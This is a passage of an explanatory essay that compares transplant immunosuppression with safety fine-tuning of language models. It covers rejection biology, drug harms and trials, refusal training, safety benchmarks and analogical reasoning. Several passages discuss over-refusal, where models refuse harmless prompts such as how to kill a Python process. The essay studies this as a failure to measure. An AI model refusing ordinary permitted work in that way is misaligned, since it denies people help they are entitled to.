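# Does heavy safety training weaken AI models as immunosuppression weakens patients? The analogy and what can be measured

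## Organ rejection, immunosuppression and safety fine-tuning

Immunosuppression is drug treatment that weakens the immune response so that the body does not reject a transplanted organ. Safety fine-tuning is further training of a capable language model so that it refuses harmful requests or avoids other unwanted behaviour. In both cases, doctors or developers want to suppress one unwanted response and keep the others.

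### Why the body attacks a transplanted organ

In December 1954, Joseph Murray and his colleagues performed the first successful kidney transplant. The donor and recipient were identical twins, so the recipient's immune system did not recognize the kidney as foreign. Transplants between people who weren't identical twins remained uncommon for three decades, until the drug cyclosporine became available, according to *Maintenance Immunosuppression in Kidney Transplantation* (Khan, Hanna and colleagues, 2025). American hospitals performed 49,064 organ transplants in 2025, more than half of them kidneys, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026).

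Most donors and recipients differ in a set of surface proteins called human leukocyte antigens (HLA). Nearly every cell carries these proteins, which hold short fragments of protein on the outside of the cell. T cells, a type of white blood cell, bind those fragments with a receptor. Receptors vary from one T cell to the next, so a viral fragment fits only a few T cells, which then multiply and attack.

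HLA varies so much between people that doctors can almost never find a complete match, as Karahan, Claas and Heidt (2021) explain in *Heterologous Immunity of Virus-Specific T Cells Leading to Alloreactivity*. The body also cannot remove in advance the T cells that react to a stranger's HLA. T cells mature in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone. Those that cannot bind the body's own HLA die there, and so do those that bind the body's own fragments too strongly, according to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *The dual role of T cells in solid organ transplant rejection*. The donor's HLA is absent from the thymus, so T cells that happen to bind it survive.

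Betjes and De Weerd (2023), in *Lowering maintenance immune suppression in elderly kidney transplant recipients*, estimate that roughly 5–10% of a person's T cells can react to donor HLA. Karahan and colleagues give a wider range, 1–10%. For an ordinary antigen (a molecule that provokes an immune response), the figure is usually well below 0.1%. Betjes and De Weerd estimate that only about one in a hundred of the donor-reactive cells reacts strongly enough to release cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive an immune attack. These cells are the most likely to destroy the graft.

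To become active, a T cell that contacts donor HLA also needs a second signal, which comes when CD28, a molecule on its surface, binds a partner on the cell that presents the antigen. According to Khan and colleagues, calcium then flows into the T cell and switches on the enzyme calcineurin. Calcineurin removes phosphate from the protein NFAT, which then enters the nucleus and turns on the gene for interleukin-2. The T cell secretes interleukin-2 and makes receptors for it, so it stimulates itself. That stimulus passes through the protein mTOR and pushes the cell to copy its DNA and divide.

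The descendants of that cell damage the graft. CD8 T cells kill graft cells directly by releasing the proteins perforin and granzyme, which make the target cell self-destruct. CD4 T cells act mostly through other cells, releasing cytokines that activate scavenger cells and helping B cells make antibodies against the donor's tissue.

Doctors classify organ rejection by its timing (Li, Ding and Cai, *Organ Transplantation*, 2026). Antibodies already in the recipient's blood cause hyperacute rejection within minutes to hours. Testing before surgery has made this form uncommon. Acute rejection develops over days to months, through T cells, antibodies or both. Chronic rejection scars the organ and narrows its blood vessels over months to years.

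### What the drugs block

The main drugs each interrupt the T cell's activation at a different point. The table follows the account by Khan and colleagues.

| Drug class | Examples | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Calcineurin inhibitors | tacrolimus, cyclosporine | activation of NFAT, and so production of interleukin-2 |
| Corticosteroids | prednisone | production of cytokines |
| Antiproliferative drugs | mycophenolic acid, azathioprine | the DNA synthesis that a dividing cell needs |
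| mTOR inhibitors | sirolimus, everolimus | the growth signal that interleukin-2 sends |
| Co-stimulation blockers | belatacept | the second signal, through CD28 |

Patients usually take several of these drugs at once. Of the adults who received a kidney in the United States in 2024, 70.4% started on tacrolimus, mycophenolate and steroids, and 23.0% on the first two alone, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Doctors combine the drugs because targeting several pathways works better and allows a lower dose of each, according to Goerlich, Stich and colleagues (2026) in *Short-term mycophenolic acid withdrawal is associated with temporal changes in immune cell composition*. Heart, lung and liver recipients take much the same combination. It works well in the short run. Among adults who received a kidney in 2023, between 5.4% and 7.4%, depending on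 age group, had an acute rejection within a year.

None of the standard drugs is antigen-specific. Tacrolimus blocks calcineurin, which does the same job in a T cell that responds to influenza as in one that responds to the donor's kidney. Sometimes a single T cell responds to both a virus and donor tissue. In laboratory work that Karahan and colleagues review, about 45% of virus-specific T-cell clones also reacted to foreign HLA. Studies of human recipients have not firmly shown that this overlap leads to worse outcomes. But even a drug that removed every graft-reactive T cell and no others would remove some of the cells that fight viruses.

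### How developers train a language model

A language model is a function that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's next-token predictions across a very large body of text.

The Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 model family, which makes the process unusually easy to see. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine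 days.

Those nine days went on fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on smaller and more selective data. Developers commonly use some mix of these methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce good responses to given prompts. The datasets can be large: the one in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, holds 9.01 million samples.
- **Preference training** uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. A popular version, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights so that the better response gains probability relative to the worse one.
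- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgements or, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, from a fixed rule that checks whether the answer is correct.

The last of these methods produced the first well-known reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published an account of its training. Supervised fine-tuning on worked chains of reasoning can also produce reasoning models.

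Reasoning training can undo earlier safety work. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 65.2% to 91.6%, but the harmful score, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, also rose, from 16.7 to 60.4. A developer who wants to release such a model therefore has a reason to add safety fine-tuning after the reasoning training.

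### Training a model to refuse

Developers can add safety data at any stage of fine-tuning, but a model does not always become safer at each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the smaller Olmo 3 model on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. For the ordinary chat version, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after preference training, and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning, the final stage. The final rate for the reasoning version was 7.6%. Because the stages and versions differ in data as well as method, we cannot tell from these figures which method made the model safer.

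Researchers isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning by training a finished model on safety data alone, or nearly alone. The model just before that step is the baseline for measuring any loss. Huang and colleagues used two datasets of 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, the response to every harmful request is the same one-line thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model first reasons at length about why the request is a problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used only 80 harmful requests, which shared eight stock refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with normal answers, which give the model examples of when not to refuse. Preference training can also teach refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that the choice of training method changes how the model computes a refusal internally, independently of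 the choice of data.

In an invented example of a training pair, the request is "Write a text message that looks like it came from my neighbour's bank, so that she sends me her password." The response is "I can't help with that. The message would be a way to steal from your neighbour."

In a training step, the model receives the request and computes a probability for each token of the response, given the tokens before it. Suppose that it starts by giving "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" only 0.05. The training data has "I" in that place, so the model incurs a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Had it given "I" a probability of 0.10, the loss would have been 2.3. The loss for the whole response is the sum over its tokens:

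L(θ) = − Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the response's token at position t, and θ stands for all the weights. The training program then works out the gradient ∇L, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. In the simplest version it moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

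The learning rate η sets the size of the update. At the model's output, the gradient pushes the raw score for "I" up in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the raw score for "Sure" down in proportion to 0.60. To produce that shift, the program adjusts weights throughout the model.

Huang and colleagues set η to 0.00005 and let training change every weight. They used AdamW, a refinement of the rule above that rescales the gradient so that a typical weight moves by about η or less at each step. One step hardly alters what the model writes, but they went through their 1,000 examples five times. This training slightly changed numbers that the model also uses for every other request, including algebra, rather than storing an instruction about bank messages. Some developers limit the change instead. *Before Retrieval Begins* kept the original weights fixed, trained a much smaller set of additional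 ones, and merged the two at the end.

### What the benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Four capability benchmarks matter most here. GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that require PhD-level knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. MATH500 has 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. AIME24 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, including law and engineering, and each question has up to ten options.

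Strong models now score near the maximum on some of these tests. By December 2025, the 32-billion-weight Olmo reasoning model scored 96.2% on MATH and 80.6% on AIME24, though only 57.5% on GPQA. A test on which models score near the maximum is a poor way to rank the best ones, but it can still detect a drop in a model's performance.

Safety benchmarks check for two opposite failures: answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). The harmful score measures the first. To calculate it, Huang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for harm, and had a separate moderation model judge the replies. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on this measure, but XSTest would detect its over-refusal. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to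 kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 prompts that a model should refuse.

Do transplant drugs and safety fine-tuning also weaken wanted responses when they suppress an unwanted one, and if so, can anyone measure the damage?

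## What preventing rejection costs the patient

Transplant drugs harm patients in two ways. The first is direct toxicity to the kidneys, pancreas or liver, which would occur even if the patient never met a germ. The second is lost protection, where the weakened immune system fails to stop an infection or cancer that it would otherwise have stopped. The difference matters in drug design because a drug that acted only on T cells would spare the kidneys, but patients would still get more infections unless it also left alone the T cells that fight germs.

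### Damage to the kidneys and metabolism

Calcineurin inhibitors such as tacrolimus injure kidneys, including the transplanted kidneys they protect. As Li and colleagues describe in *Organ Transplantation*, the drugs narrow the small arteries that feed the kidney's filters, and higher doses narrow them more. Less blood reaches the filters, so they clear less waste. Over time the arteries deteriorate, the kidney tissue scars in stripes, and the tubules that process urine shrink. *Reduced Exposure to Calcineurin Inhibitors in Renal Transplantation* (Ekberg, Tedesco-Silva and colleagues, 2007) cites a series of 99 people who took cyclosporine after a kidney and pancreas transplant. Ten years later, virtually all of them had kidney damage from the drug, and the median time to the first lesion was six months.

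Transplant patients can develop diabetes in more than one way. According to Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Posttransplant complications*, the main cause is poorly working β cells, the cells in the pancreas that release insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. A weaker response to insulin adds to the problem. Corticosteroids also affect glucose production. According to Gabrielli, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Immunosuppressant Drugs After Liver Transplant*, the steroid binds a receptor inside the cell, and the pair moves into the nucleus and acts on genes for enzymes that make new glucose. In a six-month trial of 538 kidney recipients that Ekberg and colleagues cite, 5.4% of patients on tacrolimus, mycophenolate and steroids developed diabetes, compared with 0.4% of patients who took daclizumab, an antibody that blocks the interleukin-2 receptor,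 instead of the steroids.

Blood fats rise partly because mTOR inhibitors remove a brake on SREBP, a protein that turns on fat-making genes in the liver. The liver then makes more fat, and triglycerides build up in the blood. Blood pressure rises partly because the tightened kidney arteries carry less blood to the kidney, which makes it retain salt.

Diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats are common after a liver transplant. *The Muscle-Liver Immunometabolic Axis in Liver Transplantation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which 19.2% of recipients had developed diabetes after one year, 25.8% after five years and 45.0% after ten. *Liver transplantation for homozygous familial hypercholesterolaemia* (Thompson, Walji and Cegla, 2025) gives ranges of 35–55% for sustained high blood pressure and 40–66% for abnormal blood fats.

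The drugs did not cause all of this. Many people on the waiting list for a liver already have obesity, diabetes or high blood pressure. In 2021, 19.3% of those waiting in the United States had a liver disease caused by metabolic problems, according to Gabrielli and colleagues. People also develop diabetes as they age, and the ten-year figure has no comparison group of people who did not take the drugs.

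Mycophenolic acid comes closer to acting on immune cells alone. It blocks an enzyme that cells use to make guanine, one of the building blocks of DNA. Most cells have another way to get guanine, but lymphocytes (T cells and B cells) depend mainly on this one. The drug therefore slows lymphocytes more than most other cells, though it can still upset the gut.

### Why infections follow a timetable

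An opportunistic infection comes from an organism that a healthy immune system normally controls. Several important organisms of this kind are viruses that most adults already carry, such as cytomegalovirus (CMV) and Epstein–Barr virus (EBV). The immune system never clears these viruses, which persist in a few cells. When one starts to multiply, T cells recognise viral fragments on the infected cell's surface and kill the cell. In a patient on tacrolimus, those T cells multiply less, so the virus can outpace them.

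In the first month after surgery, most infections come from wounds, catheters, resistant bacteria in the hospital, or germs that the new organ may carry from the donor. Few of these infections involve latent viruses, and some would happen after any major operation.

Opportunistic infections are most common between the first and sixth months after a transplant, when doctors give the most intense immunosuppression. BK virus, which can damage a transplanted kidney, and tuberculosis tend to reactivate during this period. As Liu and colleagues note, preventive medicines now limit CMV and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia during these months. Some CMV disease therefore appears later. After about six months, most patients take lower doses and mainly get infections that are common in the community. Patients who stay on heavy immunosuppression remain at risk of opportunistic infection.

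In one recent group of liver recipients, 45% had at least one infection within six months. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 70% of kidney recipients have one within three years. We can't tell from either figure how many infections the drugs caused, because both include the bladder infections and pneumonias that sick people get anyway. The timing of infections is better evidence of the drugs' effect, because the type of infection changes as the dose changes.

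### Why virus-related cancers rise most

Researchers usually express cancer risk as a standardised incidence ratio (SIR), the number of cases in a group divided by the number expected at the general population's rates:

SIR = O / E, where E = Σᵢ rᵢTᵢ

O is the number of cancer cases observed among recipients. For each combination of age and sex i, rᵢ is the general population's cancer rate and Tᵢ is the total years of follow-up for recipients in that group. A ratio of 1 means that recipients developed cancer at the same rate as the general population, allowing for age and sex.

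*De novo malignancy in organ transplant recipients in Taiwan* reports 231 cancers among kidney recipients, 3.33 times the expected number (about 69). The observed rate was 1,101 cases per 100,000 person-years. Dividing by 3.33 gives an expected rate of about 331, so the excess was roughly 770 cases per 100,000 person-years, or about eight extra cancers a year among every 1,000 recipients.

The largest American figures cover 175,732 transplants from 1987 to 2008. Iizuka, Hoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Immunosuppressants/Immunomodulators and Malignancy*, report the ratios for individual cancers, including these:

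| Cancer | SIR | Infection that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaposi sarcoma | 61.46 | human herpesvirus 8 |
| Lip | 16.78 | none in this classification |
| Liver | 11.56 | hepatitis B and C |
| Vulva | 7.60 | human papillomavirus |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 7.54 | Epstein–Barr virus |
| Anus | 5.84 | human papillomavirus |
| Kidney | 4.65 | none |
| Lung | 1.97 | none |
| Prostate | 0.92 | none |
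| Breast | 0.85 | none |

These ratios range from below 1 to above 60, and most of the high ones are for cancers that viruses can cause. If the drugs weakened every defence against cancer equally, the ratios would be similar.

Lymphoma is the best-understood case. EBV first infects cells in the throat and then persists in a small number of B cells. When the virus reactivates, it makes the infected B cells live longer and multiply. T cells normally kill these B cells, but if drugs suppress the T cells, the B cells keep dividing, and each division is another chance for a mutation that makes growth permanent. The result is post-transplant lymphoproliferative disease, which ranges from a harmless-looking excess of lymphocytes to aggressive lymphoma. Liu and colleagues estimate that 55–65% of cases involve EBV. Tumours not started by a virus have no viral fragments on their cells, so T cells have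 less to recognise, and weakening the T cells probably makes less difference.

In the American ratios, kidney cancer is almost five times as common as expected, and Iizuka and colleagues classify both it and lip cancer as unrelated to infection. The ratios don't support the stronger claim by Liu and colleagues that every cancer with a substantially increased risk is linked to a virus. Some immunosuppressants also promote cancer directly. Azathioprine interferes with DNA repair in sun-damaged skin cells, and a 2016 meta-analysis found that patients who took it had 1.56 times the odds of squamous cell skin cancer. Calcineurin inhibitors raise the level of a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. Inhibitors of mTOR have the opposite effect and slow tumour growth, even though they also suppress the immune system. Cancer after a transplant therefore results partly from lost immune protection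 and partly from direct drug toxicity, in proportions that depend on the drug.

A large relative increase in risk also doesn't necessarily mean many more patients. Kaposi sarcoma is so rare in the general population that even a 61-fold increase adds few cases. Lymphoma and cancers of the lung, liver and kidney together made up 43% of cancers in transplant recipients, compared with 21% of cancers in the general population, according to OncLive's *Transplant recipients have higher risk of diverse cancers*.

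These complications now kill more recipients than rejection does, at least among people with new livers. More than 40% of deaths occur in the first year, Thompson and colleagues report from American registry data, mostly from infection and cardiovascular disease. Cancer deaths tend to come later, and deaths from rejection or a failed graft are relatively infrequent. Among long-term survivors, Gabrielli and colleagues attribute 16.4% of deaths to cancers related to immunosuppression and 10.5% to opportunistic infections, the two leading causes. (They also give an 11-fold increase in cancer risk for liver recipients, which is hard to square with the two- to threefold increase in Thompson and colleagues' review or the Taiwanese ratio of 3.37.)

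### How much of the harm comes from the drugs

Studies in several countries have found similar overall increases in cancer. *Mortality risk after cancer diagnosis in kidney transplant recipients* reports a ratio of 2.47 for all cancers among English kidney recipients. *Cancer risks in recipients of renal transplants* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2017), which pooled 79,988 kidney recipients, reports 2.89. But all the studies share a bias, because recipients, unlike most of the general population, have had an organ fail, and the illness that destroyed the organ may also cause cancer.

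Liver cancer is the clearest example. The American ratio of 11.56 is weaker evidence against the drugs than it looks. CancerConnect's *Organ Transplant Recipients Have Increased Cancer Risk* reports that the risk was higher only among liver recipients, although heart and kidney recipients take similar drugs. Liver recipients often had cirrhosis or hepatitis, and some received the transplant because they already had liver cancer. Kidney cancer risk was highest in kidney recipients but also raised in heart and liver recipients, so the original illness probably explains some of the excess but not all of it.

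Outside transplantation, Iizuka and colleagues note that patients with rheumatoid arthritis had two to four times the usual rate of lymphoproliferative disease even before doctors began treating them with methotrexate, an immunosuppressant. Researchers who began a study after methotrexate was introduced could easily have attributed the whole increase to the drug.

Selection can also hide harm. Surgeons screen transplant candidates for cancer and turn some away, which may be why the ratios for breast and prostate cancer are below 1. To isolate the drugs' effect, a doctor would need to observe the same patient with the transplant but without the drugs, which is impossible. A developer can make the equivalent comparison by keeping a copy of the model from before safety fine-tuning.

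Reducing immunosuppression is the first treatment for post-transplant lymphoproliferative disease, and some of the growths disappear without chemotherapy. Iizuka and colleagues report that the mildest forms and most of the intermediate ones regress after patients stop the drugs. A tumour that shrinks when T cells recover is good evidence that weak T cells had let it grow. People with AIDS provide similar evidence, because they have weak T cells without taking transplant drugs and also had high rates of lymphoma. The frequency of non-Hodgkin lymphoma among them halved after combination HIV treatment was introduced.

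### What happens when doctors assign the dose at random

Random assignment removes the confounding, because the groups differ only by chance before treatment starts. The Symphony trial, which Ekberg and colleagues ran at 83 hospitals in 15 countries, is among the most informative randomized trials. They assigned 1,645 kidney recipients to four regimens and followed them for a year. All the patients took mycophenolate and corticosteroids. One group also received a standard dose of cyclosporine. The other three groups each received a low dose of one drug (cyclosporine, tacrolimus or sirolimus), along with daclizumab for the first two months.

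| Outcome at 12 months | Standard cyclosporine | Low cyclosporine | Low tacrolimus | Low sirolimus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute rejection, confirmed by biopsy | 25.8% | 24.0% | 12.3% | 37.2% |
| Kidney filtration (ml per minute) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Opportunistic infection | 26.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Diabetes | 6.0% | 4.2% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Diarrhoea | 15.6% | 13.0% | 25.3% | 19.5% |

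The two cyclosporine groups come closest to a dose comparison. In the standard group, doctors aimed for blood levels of 150–300 nanograms per millilitre for three months and 100–200 after that. In the low-dose group, they aimed for 50–100 throughout. Opportunistic infections were 3.2 percentage points less common at the low dose. But with about 400 patients in each group, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so chance alone could have produced it. Only the low-dose group received daclizumab, which further complicates the comparison.

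Patients on tacrolimus had half as many rejections as those on standard cyclosporine, and they also had fewer opportunistic infections, so the results don't fit a simple trade between rejection and infection. Their kidney function was better too, but they had more diabetes and far more diarrhoea. One likely reason for the lower infection rate is that doctors treat a rejection with extra immunosuppression, so a regimen that prevents rejection can reduce a patient's total exposure. Average steroid doses were lower in the tacrolimus group than in the standard cyclosporine group. Sirolimus did worse on nearly every important measure. It had the most rejection, and 53.2% of patients on it had a serious adverse event, compared with about 44% in each of the other groups.

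The trial could not reliably measure cancer risk, because only four to nine patients in each group developed cancer within the year and most tumours take longer than that to appear. So the evidence is strongest for harms that are common and appear quickly. Doctors still depend largely on comparisons with the general population to judge the risk of cancer, the harm that kills the most long-term survivors.

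More recent trials isolate the effect of a single drug. In BESTOW, researchers randomly assigned kidney recipients to tacrolimus or tegoprubart, an experimental antibody that blocks a different T-cell signal. All patients received the same antibody treatment at surgery, followed by mycophenolate and steroids. After 12 months, patients on tegoprubart reported fewer symptoms and better quality of life than those on tacrolimus (Steinzor, 2026, *Tegoprubart Eases Symptom Burden vs Tacrolimus After Kidney Transplant*). Because the rest of the treatment was the same, the difference probably comes from the choice between these two drugs. BESTOW was a mid-stage trial, and tegoprubart's manufacturer announced the results.

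Belatacept, the drug that blocks the T cell's second signal, separates direct toxicity from lost protection better than any other drug in common use, because it avoids much of the damage to the kidney while still weakening immunity. Long-term studies have found that kidney recipients on belatacept have better kidney function than those on calcineurin inhibitors. But doctors give it only to people who have already had Epstein-Barr virus, because people who haven't lack T cells trained against the virus and risk developing post-transplant lymphoproliferative disease on the drug.

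### Blood levels and the therapeutic window

The therapeutic window is the range of drug exposure high enough to prevent rejection and low enough to avoid serious harm. The Symphony results give a rough idea of its lower limit. In an earlier trial by some of the same doctors, patients took no calcineurin inhibitor, and 53% had an acute rejection. Ekberg and colleagues judged that cyclosporine levels below 50 nanograms per millilitre would probably not suppress the immune system enough.

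To keep a patient inside the window, doctors measure the trough level, which is the concentration of drug in the blood just before the next dose, and raise or lower the dose to reach a target level. This works reasonably well for direct toxicity, since the kidney's arteries respond to the concentration that reaches them, but less well for the immune system. Haupenthal, Rahn and colleagues (2023), in *A multicentre, patient- and assessor-blinded, non-inferiority, randomised and controlled phase II trial*, write that the tacrolimus trough "cannot sufficiently predict" rejection or infection. *Exploring the Association Between Torquetenovirus Viral Load and Immunosuppressive Drug Exposure* makes the same point about lung recipients.

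A trough level measures how much of one drug is present, but patients take two or three drugs, and their immune systems differed in strength before treatment. An 80-year-old and a 25-year-old with identical tacrolimus levels may have very different defences left. Doctors want to know the net immunosuppression, meaning how weak the immune system has become from all causes together. Gabrielli and colleagues note that no validated marker of too much or too little immunosuppression yet exists.

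### Measuring net immunosuppression with a harmless virus

The best-tested candidate marker is torque teno virus (TTV), which is present in almost everyone's blood and causes no known disease. The immune system keeps it at a low level. When immunity weakens, the virus multiplies, so the number of copies in the blood roughly indicates how much immune function remains. *Torque Teno Virus in Kidney Transplant Recipients* reports that patients with high loads get more infections, that those with low loads have more rejection, and that the load tracks individual drug levels only loosely. Measuring it could therefore add information that drug levels don't provide.

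The load also predicts how well a patient responds to a vaccine, which is a direct test of useful immune function. *Immune Monitoring Goes Viral* summarises a study of 459 kidney recipients in which those with high loads responded worse to mRNA vaccines against covid-19. But the load changes slowly, and a patient could reject a kidney before a change shows. When doctors changed only the dose of a calcineurin inhibitor in 48 kidney recipients, the virus load showed no detectable change after one month, only after two.

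The TTVguideIT trial tested whether doctors could set the dose this way. Researchers in six European countries enrolled 260 stable, low-risk kidney recipients four months after surgery and randomly assigned them to standard care or to tacrolimus dosing by virus load. *Novel Biomarkers for Rejection in Kidney Transplantation* reports thresholds of about 40,000 and 1.6 million copies per millilitre. A load above this range suggested too much immunosuppression, and one below it too little.

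The main outcome combined infection, rejection, graft loss and death. It occurred in 35% of patients in the virus-guided group and 38% in the control group, according to MedUni Vienna's *Biomarker-guided immunosuppression following kidney transplantation successfully tested* (2026). The virus-guided patients took less tacrolimus and had similar rejection rates on biopsy. The trial met its goal of showing that the new method was no worse than the old.

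The trial didn't show that virus-guided dosing is better. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval around the 3-point difference runs from roughly 15 points in favour of virus-guided dosing to 9 points against it. The reduction in infections was not statistically significant either. So these patients could safely take less tacrolimus, but we don't know whether the lower dose restored any useful protection. The combined outcome makes that harder to see, because a fall in infections and a rise in rejections would cancel out.

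The team presented the results at a congress in June 2026 and has yet to publish them in a journal. A French trial is now testing the same approach from the second year after transplantation. VIGILung, a trial in lung recipients, uses kidney function as its main outcome, so it will test whether virus-guided dosing reduces direct toxicity.

### Patients who keep a graft without drugs

A small number of recipients stop their drugs altogether and keep a working organ, which doctors call tolerance. It happens most often with livers, which provoke a weaker immune reaction than other organs and need lower doses from the start. No validated marker identifies tolerant patients in advance, so doctors have to withdraw the drugs slowly and watch for rejection, which puts the organ at risk in patients who turn out not to be tolerant.

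These patients are important despite their small number because their immune systems no longer respond to the donor's tissue, even though they take no drugs that suppress every other response too. The costs described above therefore come from using drugs that suppress T cells regardless of what those cells target, not from accepting a foreign organ.

Researchers are trying to produce the same state deliberately. In one approach, they take regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, from the patient, multiply them and return them. In another, they transplant blood-forming cells from the organ donor along with the organ. Some of the donor's cells settle in the recipient's thymus, and new T cells that bind donor HLA strongly die there, as do T cells that would attack the body's own tissue.

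## The analogy set out as an argument

Transplant drugs cost patients useful immunity because they act on T cells in general. Anyone who compares safety fine-tuning with these drugs is claiming that a model loses useful abilities for the same kind of reason. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy by shared relations: the parts of two systems can be quite unlike, provided that they are connected in the same way. Weights look nothing like T cells, but that doesn't matter if the same chain of cause and effect runs through both. Written out for language models, the argument is:

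1. A model produces unwanted and wanted behaviour with the same machinery.
2. Safety fine-tuning cannot act on the unwanted behaviour alone.
3. The harm to wanted behaviour rises with the dose, meaning the amount of safety fine-tuning.
4. Researchers can attribute the harm to safety fine-tuning and measure it.

Conclusion: heavy safety fine-tuning has a general cost, like that of immunosuppression.

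The first two premises explain why harm would occur, and the third explains why heavy training would do more harm than light training. Without the fourth, nobody could know whether the conclusion is true. All four are about models, so if experiments established them, the comparison with immunology would add little to the argument. Until then, the comparison is useful because it gives a reason to take the premises seriously and suggests what to measure.

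### When a likeness supports a prediction

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "is the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as the relation "is the same length as" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

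In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. She listed the properties of the two systems in adjacent columns, so that similarities run across the table and the relations within each system run down it. She required some of the similarities to be observable and the relations within each column to be causal. She also ruled out any analogy in which the new system was known to lack an essential property or cause of the familiar one.

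The transplant analogy fails the first requirement, since a capsule of tacrolimus and a training run have no observable property in common. But Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, rejects that requirement because many successful analogies in mathematics and physics rest on shared structure alone. He also finds the causal requirement too strict. Benjamin Franklin knew that lightning and electricity agreed in twelve respects, and that pointed metal rods attracted electricity in the laboratory. In 1749 he predicted that the rods would also attract lightning, though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve shared properties to attraction to pointed rods.

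Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, starts instead from the relationship that holds in the familiar system. When that relationship is causal, the features required for the explanation are critical and the rest are secondary. According to Easwaran's review of the book, the analogy makes its conclusion plausible if the two systems are known to share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any. Beta-blockers, for example, change heart rate in animals by blocking adrenaline receptors. Adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so it was plausible that the drugs would work in people.

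Tacrolimus makes transplant patients more vulnerable to infection because it blocks calcineurin in every T cell, including those that control viruses. This explanation requires a component shared by the wanted and unwanted responses, and a treatment that weakens that component wherever it occurs. It doesn't require a donor organ, so the fact that a language model has no clear counterpart to the organ is only a secondary difference.

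It is much less clear that safety fine-tuning weakens the machinery it changes. Blocking calcineurin can only reduce what T cells do. A training step adjusts shared weights, and for a small step the loss on some useful task changes by about

ΔL_useful ≈ −η ∇L_useful · ∇L_safety

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The safety step improves the useful task if the sum is positive and harms it if the sum is negative. Shared weights are therefore a reason to expect some effect, but not necessarily a harmful one. There is still some reason to expect harm, because developers have already tuned the reference model (the copy from just before safety fine-tuning) for useful tasks, and a large change made for another purpose is more likely to disturb that tuning than to improve it.

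Even an analogy that passes Bartha's test shows only that its conclusion deserves investigation. Easwaran notes that such an analogy can't confirm the conclusion, largely because it consists of evidence people already had. It can also mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the lines in their spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

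### What would refute each premise

Two responses can share a narrow mechanism, as when a single T cell recognises both a virus and donor tissue, or a broad one, as when all T cells depend on calcineurin.

There is evidence for narrow sharing in models. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that the harmless prompts models wrongly refuse are more similar to malicious prompts than ordinary harmless prompts are, so training pushes the weights in similar directions for the wrongly refused prompts and the malicious ones. That could explain why a model refuses a question about killing a Python process. It gives no reason to expect the model to get worse at skills like algebra, which a general weakening would have to affect too.

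*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) shows what broader sharing would involve. One layer of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀, and safety fine-tuning adds a change ΔW. Split the input into x₀, which lies along the directions that the original weights respond to, and x_Δ, which lies along the directions that the change responds to. The new output is

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ + (W₀x_Δ + ΔWx₀)

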